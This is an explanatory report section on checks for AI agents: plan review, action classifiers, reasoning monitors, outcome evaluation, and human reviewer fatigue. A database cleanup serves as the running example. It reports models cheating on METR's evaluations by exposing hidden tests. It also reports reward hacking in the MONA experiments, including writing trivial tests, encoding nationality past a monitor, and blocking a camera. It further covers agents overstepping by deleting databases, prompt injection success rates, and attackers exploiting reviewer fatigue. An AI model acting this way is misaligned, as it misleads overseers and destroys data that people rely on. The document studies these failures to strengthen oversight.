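Successful runs that break rules are sometimes much rarer. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports violations in 1 of 152 successful airline runs on τ²-bench when a rule-enforcing gate was on, and in 10 of 189 when it was off. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so a run that makes a forbidden change usually fails. But another model, running without defences, broke a rule in 17 of 98 successful airline runs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, 71 of 570 successful runs (12%) contained a violation.

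The rates therefore depend on the final test as well as the agent. Dantas and colleagues define the safe success rate as the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. If an agent completes 90 of 100 cleanups correctly but breaks a safety rule in 25 of those 90, its success rate is 90% and its safe success rate is 65%.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

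An agent can also cheat on the test itself, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

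| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose an agent solves 3 of 10 long tasks honestly, cheats on 5 and fails 2. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. Discarding cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

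METR considers none of the three estimates robust. According to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6's result and below Claude Mythos's. Whether Sol looks unremarkable or far ahead of its competitors therefore depends on how cheating is treated. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

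Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent's work should count cheating as failure, because reading the answer won't work on tasks that have no answer to read. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate what a model is capable of, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. An organisation that scores its own agents should report honest successes and cheating separately, and keep the tests where the agents cannot reach them.

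A fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Automated code review

Evaluating the result afterwards is well suited to code, because a proposed change usually does not affect live software until someone accepts it. A reviewer can still prevent harm after the agent has finished its work.

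*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated reviewer, which runs on the same underlying model as the company's coding agent but received separate training. The reviewer can search the whole code repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

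The researchers accept some extra misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers will bypass a noisy tool. They want comments with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would waste two hours, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only five minutes, no comment is worth making. For a script that deletes databases, the possible loss is large enough that even doubtful comments are worth checking, so the company should instruct the reviewer to report more. OpenAI's reviewer accepts such instructions.

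In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. This shows that many comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses problems. Authors may also follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

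Trębacz and colleagues also tested how many known problems the reviewer could find again with different amounts of computation. It found a large share of the serious ones using a small fraction of the computation that writing the code had taken, but its performance dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code as they reduced the computation. The test included only problems that people had confirmed, so it cannot reveal any that both they and the reviewer missed.

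Because the reviewer and the coding agent share a model, the researchers watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They have seen none so far, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. They also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

A reviewer could check the cleanup this way if the agent wrote a deletion script instead of deleting the databases itself. With access to the company's code, the reviewer could search for "orders-test" and might find the program that produces the quarterly report. The search would find nothing if the finance team opens the database by hand.

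### Undoing the damage

Restoring a backup may not be enough to recover from an agent's mistake. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for managing agents' state, explains that rollback has to cover both local and remote state and keep them consistent with the agent's context, the text it works from. If the company restores orders-test while the agent is still working, the agent's context will still record the database as deleted, so the agent may mistake the restored database for a leftover and delete it again.

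A safer order would be:

1. Stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and preserve the logs.
2. Restore orders-test from its exported copy under a temporary name.
3. Ask the finance team to confirm that the data is complete.
4. Reconnect the reporting software and run the report.
5. Start any remaining cleanup as a new run, with orders-test on a list of databases to keep.

Restoring the whole account to its earlier state would be simpler, but it would erase everything colleagues have done since the cleanup. After 80 days that is hardly practical, so the company needs backups that it can restore one database at a time.

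Some effects cannot be undone. If the agent emailed customer records to the wrong person, deleting the message from the company's outbox does not help the customers. The company can only reduce the consequences, for instance by warning them and replacing any exposed passwords.

### Whether to train on outcomes or on foresight

Developers also use evaluations to train agents, so when an evaluator rates an action affects what the agent learns. If the evaluator rates the deletion of orders-test immediately, training may reward a convincing explanation. If the evaluator waits for the outcome, training rewards whatever makes the outcome look good, which can include tampering with the evidence.

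*RLHS* (2025) supports judging with knowledge of the consequences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. *RLHS* shows evaluators a simulation of what would happen next before they give their ratings. An evaluator rating the orders-test deletion could see the quarterly report fail in the simulation.

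In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this feedback produced significantly more useful advice than immediate ratings, while users remained highly satisfied. Immediate ratings evidently reward some answers that only look good. The paper notes that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of complex, multi-stage processes, and an agent's work is often such a process.

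Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue against letting outcomes into the reward. Their concern is multi-step reward hacking, where the exploit takes several actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it trains the agent to choose the action *a*, in state *s*, that maximises:

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

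*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*)

*A* is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without observing the action's results. The agent gains nothing from preparing a later exploit unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, giving both exactly the same feedback:

| Task | Available exploit | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
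|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a coding problem, then code that passes them | Write correct but trivial tests | High measured score, but poor code on separate tests | Lower measured score, but better code |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording | A score that is impossible without using nationality | About the best score possible without it |
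| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera, in a simple grid world | Block the camera with a box and collect the reward twice | Used the exploit | Did not use it |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten training runs per method for the coding task and five for the loan task. In the loan data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time, so an agent could gain a lot by using nationality. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning described an English applicant more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalised this agent. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

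The settings were small. The two language-model tasks each had only two steps, and the researchers designed both to contain an exploit. For the coding task, they also told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes. After each loan summary, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its score served as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The researchers cite this result in their reply to *RLHS*. They accept that hindsight can reduce single-step exploits such as flattery, but expect it to encourage multi-step ones in more capable models. Their test shows a risk of hindsight feedback, but it does not show that *RLHS* itself fails, because *RLHS* has an evaluator rate the answer after seeing the simulated outcome.

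MONA cannot prevent an exploit that takes only one step, and the agent still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. It also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer would not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In January 2025 they considered MONA "probably unnecessary" for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. Whether to use MONA has since become a more practical question, because Sol's use of intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests looks like a multi-step exploit, although METR's account doesn't establish how the model learned to do it.

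Developers can also train on outcomes but exclude runs that broke a rule. In the airline runs that *Policy-Verified Self-Training* examined, nearly all the successful runs already complied, so this would have removed very little. Most of the information about violations was in the failed runs, which help only if the training method also uses bad examples.

Evaluating the result works better than reviewing the plan when the consequences appear in time and the agent cannot influence their measurement. Rewarding a cleanup agent for receiving no complaints within 30 days would meet neither condition, because the finance team would not yet have noticed the loss and the agent could redirect error messages. Reviewing the plan works better when the agent could tamper with the measurement and the overseer understands the steps. But an overseer who knew nothing about the quarterly report would still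 have approved the deletion.

The developer can improve the overseer's foresight by learning from past outcomes. After the loss of orders-test, people could write a rule that agents must get the owner's agreement before deleting a database, and the overseer could reward later agents for following it. Outcomes would still influence training, but only through a rule that people have read and understood.

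## Choosing and combining the checks

Every check misses some kinds of harm because the checker lacks the evidence that would reveal them. In the table, "yes" means the checker normally has that evidence. "Partly" means whether the checker has it depends on the case or on how the organisation has set up the check, and "no" means the evidence is outside what the checker sees.

| Cause of harm | Plan review | Action check | Reasoning monitor | Whole-run monitor | Result evaluation |
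|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager action | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, but often late |
| Prompt injection | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Misaligned model | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Any of these, spread over several acceptable steps | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |

A check can be wrong even when it has the evidence it needs. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, although it normally has enough information to recognise them.

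Plan review does not catch overeager actions, because an agent usually oversteps in response to something it runs into during the work, such as a permission error, that does not appear in the plan.

An action check can catch some honest mistakes. In one case Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name. The check can block this because the user never identified that job. In the database cleanup, the user named orders-test when approving its deletion, so the check would allow it.

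Prompt injection gets a "yes" under action checks because uploading passwords to an unknown address departs from the user's request, so the checker can catch it without seeing the planted text. Result evaluation gets only a "partly" because a leak can leave the cloud account unchanged. The row for a misaligned model has no "yes" because such a model has a reason to hide its aim from any check it expects.

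For the cleanup, the row on honest mistakes matters most. None of the checks reliably provides the evidence before the deletion, so someone has to ask the finance team for it.

### When review in advance pays

Asking takes time, and some actions don't justify it. Reviewing an action before it runs is worth the cost if:

*d* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *c*

The values below are assumptions for deleting one database, with working time at $100 an hour.

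| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Chance that the review catches the harm | 75% |
| *p* | Probability that the action is harmful | 2% |
| *L* | Loss if it is | $40,000 |
| *r* | Share of the loss that the company can recover afterwards | Depends on the backup |
| *c* | Cost of the review | $50, for half an hour of investigation |

Without a backup, the review saves an average of 0.75 × 0.02 × $40,000 = $600 per database. A backup reduces that saving:

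| Backup | *r* | Average saving from review | Does a $50 review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one that disappears with the database | 0 | $600 | Yes |
| Separate copy, never tested, with an 80% chance of working | 0.76 | $144 | Yes |
| Separate copy that has passed a trial restore | 0.95 | $30 | No |

The value for the untested copy is 0.8 × 0.95, since even a working copy recovers only 95% of the loss.

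Nobody knows *p* precisely, so it can be easier to work out how large it must be for the review to be worthwhile. Here the threshold is 1 in 600 without a backup and 1 in 30 with a tested one. A reviewer who can't put a number on the risk may still be confident that it is above 1 in 600.

People can easily overestimate *r*. PocketOS had backups, but according to the founder's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, they were on the same storage volume as the live data. A single call to the cloud provider could wipe both without confirmation, so the backups gave no protection against this mistake. Tom's Hardware reports that the provider later recovered the data, apparently in full, after first indicating that it could not. PocketOS still had a 30-hour outage. An estimate of *r* should therefore include only recovery methods arranged and tested beforehand,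 and it should count the outage as a loss. The provider has since widened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, which raises *r* for covered customers who notice the mistake in time.

The rule uses averages, but a company that could not survive losing a database should review any plan to delete it, even if the review costs more than it saves on average. The rule also doesn't suit harm to other people, such as leaked medical records, because the company has no right to trade that harm against its own working time.

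The rule also makes permission prompts look worth far more than they cost. If a prompt takes ten seconds, it costs about $0.28, and with the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, it would save $109 per unprotected database. But this calculation leaves out that other checks may already have caught what the person would catch, and that each prompt uses attention the person may need for the next one.

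### What two checks miss together

If two checks fail independently, multiplying their miss rates gives the share of harmful cases that get past both. An action check that misses 17% and a reasoning monitor that misses 20% would together miss 3.4%. But the cases that get past one check are often hard for the other as well. The general formula is:

joint miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂|₁

Here *m*₁ is the miss rate of one check, and *m*₂|₁ is the other's miss rate on the cases the first check missed. If the reasoning monitor missed everything the action check missed, it would catch no additional cases, and the joint miss rate would be 17%.

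In Anthropic's study, people and a classifier judged the same dangerous commands, so readers can calculate the overlap between the two. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
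| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's decisions, they would have refused the same share of the 116 commands that it allowed, or about 16 (116 × 143 ÷ 1,053). They refused 6, so adding a person to the classifier raised the number of commands caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). Together they missed 10.4% of commands, compared with 9.5% under independence.

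In the cleanup, the prompt seemed to save $109, but with the classifier already in place it would save less than $5, because the testers' contribution falls from 143 commands to 6.

The gap between 6 and 16 is probably too large to be chance if the 1,053 cases are independent. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if the 116 misses came from a few repeated commands, the evidence is much weaker. The testers also made their decisions without a classifier screening the commands first. Someone who knows that a classifier has approved a command might read it less carefully, which would increase the overlap. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the result may not hold for less obvious ones.

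A second check has to be good at the task as well as different from the first. The testers added so little mainly because they were weak at the task, not because their catches overlapped with the classifier's. Even if they had caught 16 of the classifier's misses, the combined catch rate would have been only 90.5%. A careful reviewer who caught half of all the classifier's misses would raise it to 94.5%.

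A test of prompt injections also shows why a check's general score can mislead. Trajectory Labs, which ran the test for Anthropic, found that 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when Codex had full access, and 5.83% when it used Auto-review. So roughly 31% of the attacks that could get past the model also got past Auto-review and its sandbox. In OpenAI's tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer let through only 0.7% of synthetic injections of certain kinds. The two tests used different attacks, OpenAI has since released a new version, and Anthropic has an interest in the comparison. Still, a second check in real use receives mainly the attacks that have already fooled the agent, so a test on ordinary examples will tend to overstate how well the check works.

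Adding checks also adds false alarms. If either of two checks can block an action, and each independently flags 5% of harmless actions, together they block 9.75% of harmless actions (1 − 0.95²). Blocking only when both flag an action cuts this to 0.25%, but a harmful action goes ahead if either check misses it. It makes sense to let either check block a deletion, while for an easily reversed change it may be enough to block only when both flag it.

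### Making failures less alike

The most promising way to reduce overlap is to give the checks different evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this on simulated supplier payments. Twelve monitors, built from four small models, each compared a proposed payment with one of three records: the invoice e-mail, the company's own vendor record or the vendor's website. An attacker who tampered with one record could fool the monitors that read it but not those that read another, so three models offer little more protection than one if they all read the same forged invoice.

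Zanolini then compared two kinds of approval rule on new data. The best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% of correct payments. A rule that required approval from readers of at least two different records blocked 0.9% and was equally safe.

The rule can still fail. One planted note persuaded so many monitors to reject a correct payment that those still approving it had all read the same record. Adding a simple program to compare the payment details with the company's vendor record fixed this for the attacks tested, because text cannot persuade such a program. The study is an independent preprint that covers only payments, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere.

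Its two-record rule would also fail in the cleanup if the company chose the wrong records. Suppose one monitor reads the connection log and another searches the company's code for "orders-test". Neither finds any sign of use, because finance opens the database by hand once a quarter. In Zanolini's test, each record was enough to establish the correct payment details, but an empty log or search result doesn't establish that nobody needs a database. The company has to require the owner's agreement, however many other sources suggest that the deletion is safe.

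Changing the model helps less than changing the evidence. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found no detectable benefit from combining equally skilled monitors from different model families. An organisation should therefore first seek the most capable monitor it can trust.

Fixed rules and models fail in different ways. A model can misread "remove the unused test databases" as consent to delete a seventh database when the user meant only six. A rule that allows only those six identifiers prevents this mistake, but it can still allow the wrong database to be deleted if someone put the wrong identifier on the list. Auto mode now combines both approaches. Its classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them. To take one of these actions, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

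An action check that cannot see the agent's reasoning works well alongside a reasoning monitor. If the agent hides its aim behind innocent-looking reasoning, the action check can still block a forbidden deletion. If the agent plans to use an administrator's credential later but has so far only read files, the reasoning monitor can stop it before it attempts anything forbidden. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend using the two together. However, both checks can miss honest mistakes. Neither would stop the agent that deletes orders-test, because its reasoning is innocent and the action is approved.

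Anthropic divides the checks against prompt injection in a similar way. In auto mode, a program scans the material that the agent reads and warns the agent about anything that looks like a planted instruction. The classifier that checks whether the agent's actions are authorised never receives that material. To succeed, an injection has to escape the scan, redirect the agent, and lead to an action that the classifier accepts.

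The division can fail when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a classifier that checks only the second agent may treat an unauthorised task as authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the instruction before the handover, while the user's request is still available for comparison.

### Human attention as a limited supply

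A person can supply facts that no model has, but only for a limited number of decisions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens when a system sends more cases to a reviewer who gets tired. The simulation used 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult. A model scored the risk of each action, and the system sent every action above a chosen score to the reviewer and allowed the rest.

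Turan assumed that the reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews would be:

*R*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before getting tired. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls to 60% by the 45th review and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
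|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than letting the model allow about a third of them. Routine requests tire the reviewer, who is then more likely to let through a dangerous action later in the queue.

Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of real people. The percentages are high partly because the risk scores were poor on such difficult cases. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, which fits the assumption, but they also missed most dangerous commands early on. Real reviewers may start well below the perfect reliability that Turan assumed.

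The table also suggests that increasing review capacity can help more than adjusting the share of cases sent for review. Sending the best share instead of every case lowers the rate of dangerous actions let through by 13 to 17 percentage points. Raising capacity from 10 reviews to 50 lowers the rate at the best share by 34 points. A second reviewer, a break for the current one, or fewer routine requests from other systems could increase capacity.

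Attackers can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones. Turan simulated this for a reviewer who could handle 25 reviews. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attack hidden behind 50 routine actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, attacks failed until there were about 100 routine actions.

A company can watch for signs that its reviewers are tiring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, or spend no more time on complex requests than on simple ones. Neither sign is conclusive, since an experienced reviewer may just be faster. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some people described approving commands without examining them, but no single behaviour consistently distinguished good oversight from bad.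 Planting requests that are known to be bad is still the better test.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating people between tasks and separating the reviewer from whoever benefits from the agent's work. For example, the user who wants to reduce the storage bill should not be the only person who approves the deletions.

### Choosing when to interrupt

Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 agent products prompt users to approve individual operations while the agent works. If people can make only a few of these decisions well, the system has to select which ones to send them.

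*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. Every checkpoint takes time, but checking too late takes more if something has gone wrong, because the user must return to the last confirmed step, find the first error, correct it and wait for the agent to redo the rest. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, a run has about a 40% chance of containing an error. The paper's model uses the chance of error at each step and the time each task takes to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time. It generally places checkpoints closer together where the agent is less reliable.

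In a simulated test with 48 participants, these intermediate checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. However, the model accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo any failed step. It would suit the early part of the cleanup, where the agent gathers information about the databases. It can't be used to decide when to check a permanent deletion, because redoing the step would not bring the data back.

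People seem to want control most where they can't take an action back. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with an agent. The students' desire for the agent to ask first was highest when it e-mailed a professor, averaging 4.65 out of 5. It was lower when the agent checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, a task with higher stakes, perhaps because the students could verify the answer themselves. Only one task sent anything to an outsider, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility to others.

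Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, describe a coding agent that learns when to interrupt. It first applies hard rules that the developer has set, such as never editing a production folder. A statistical model then scores each remaining action on features such as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In their demonstration, the scores lead to three outcomes:

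- Above 0.90, the action runs without notice and appears only in the closing summary.
- Between 0.20 and 0.90, it runs, but the agent flags it for inspection afterwards.
- Below 0.20, the agent stops and asks.

The test covered only 11 operations. A language model judged that a cautious developer would want to see four of them, and Hedwig asked about all four and two others. For a permissive developer, the model judged that no questions were needed, but Hedwig asked four. The developers' past decisions were synthetic, and no real users took part.

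Another problem with learning from approvals is that if a tired developer approves everything, the system will learn to stop asking. Hedwig also doesn't yet take into account whether an action is reversible, so it could run a deletion in the middle band and flag it for inspection after the data is gone. In the cleanup, a hard rule should govern every deletion, and learned scores should affect only actions that someone can undo.

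What a person can do when the agent pauses also matters. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents service can either ask the user to confirm an action or hand control to a person who can change the action's details before it runs. The finance team needs the second option because it may need to approve only five of the six databases on a list.

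The *Singapore Consensus* also reports an Anthropic finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often. These users apparently keep watching the work after they stop approving each action themselves, so they need to be able to see clearly what the agent is doing and stop it quickly.

### A full arrangement for the database cleanup

The company can combine the checks for the cleanup by having people supply the missing facts before the run and using programs to enforce their decisions during it.

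| Stage | What the check covers | Who or what does it | What stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Whether anyone needs each database | Its owner, with the connection records attached | A refusal, no reply or an unknown owner |
| Trial period | Whether anyone misses the databases while the company blocks connections for 100 days | The people who use them, and a program that logs attempts to connect | A complaint or an attempt to connect, which restores access |
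| Final approval | The exact identifiers and a trial restore of each copy | An engineer who did not request the cleanup | A failed restore or an identifier that doesn't match |
| Each deletion | Identifier, owner's agreement, separate copy and recent connections | Fixed rules in the deletion tool | Any mismatch |
| Other commands | Whether the user authorised them | A classifier that cannot read the agent's reasoning | A block, or a pause after three blocks in a row |
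| The run so far | Doubts, workarounds and changes to backups or permissions | A monitor that reads the reasoning, actions and results | An alarm, which pauses the run until the engineer has examined it |
| Afterwards | Differences between the expected and actual state of the account | A program, then an engineer from another team | An unexplained difference, which blocks further cleanups |

During the investigation, the agent has read-only access. After final approval, it receives a credential that can delete only the approved databases and expires when the run ends. To add a database or use another permission, the agent must submit the changed plan for approval again.

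Two checks could now stop the agent from deleting orders-test. Finance will probably object when it receives the plan. If the person who replies has forgotten about the quarterly report, the mistake will show up during the trial period.

If each database has a tested copy, a $50 investigation would cost more than it saves on average under the earlier assumptions. A message that takes the owner five minutes costs about $8. Even if it catches half of the mistakes, it saves an average of $20 (0.5 × 0.02 × $40,000 × 0.05). Nobody has to answer a prompt during the run unless something goes wrong.

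The company can also estimate how many mistakes will get past both checks. Suppose that 100 such cleanups cover 600 databases, and 12 of them are still in use. The owners overlook 3 of the 12. The trial period alone would miss only one, a database that the auditors open once a year. If the checks failed independently, both would miss 2% of the databases in use (3/12 × 1/12), or about a quarter of a database. But rare use can cause both checks to fail, because an owner is most likely to forget a database that nobody has opened for months. If the auditors' database is among the three that the owners overlooked, the agent deletes it, and the joint miss rate is 8% (1/12). The company could then recover the data only from an exported copy kept for longer than a year.

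After the run, the engineer reads the full record. For runs without irreversible actions, the random sample should include commands that the classifier allowed, because reviewing only the commands it blocked would not reveal what it missed. The company should also occasionally plant a bad entry in the plans it sends to owners.

Now suppose that the auditors look for their database ten months later and find it gone. The company restores it from the exported copy, and then changes the earlier checks:

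1. It looks for other databases that earlier cleanups removed on the same assumption. This comes first, because their copies will expire.
2. It adds every team that uses a database to the register, along with the date of its next expected use. The plan then goes to those teams as well as to the owner.
3. It changes the deletion tool so that it refuses to delete a database before that date has passed.
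4. It adds the case to the tests for reviewers and monitors, in a version with different names so that nobody simply recognises it.
5. It updates *p* with the new failure and *r* with the actual cost of the restoration.

Alexey Grigorev made similar changes within a day of losing his course platform's database. His timeline on alexeyondata shows that he turned on deletion protection, set up separate backups, and moved the file that records his cloud resources from his old computer to shared storage. These changes work even if nobody reads the next plan more carefully. Before adding another permission prompt in response to an incident, a company should check whether a rule, a better record or a separate copy would prevent the same loss, because its reviewers will have to answer that prompt in every later run.
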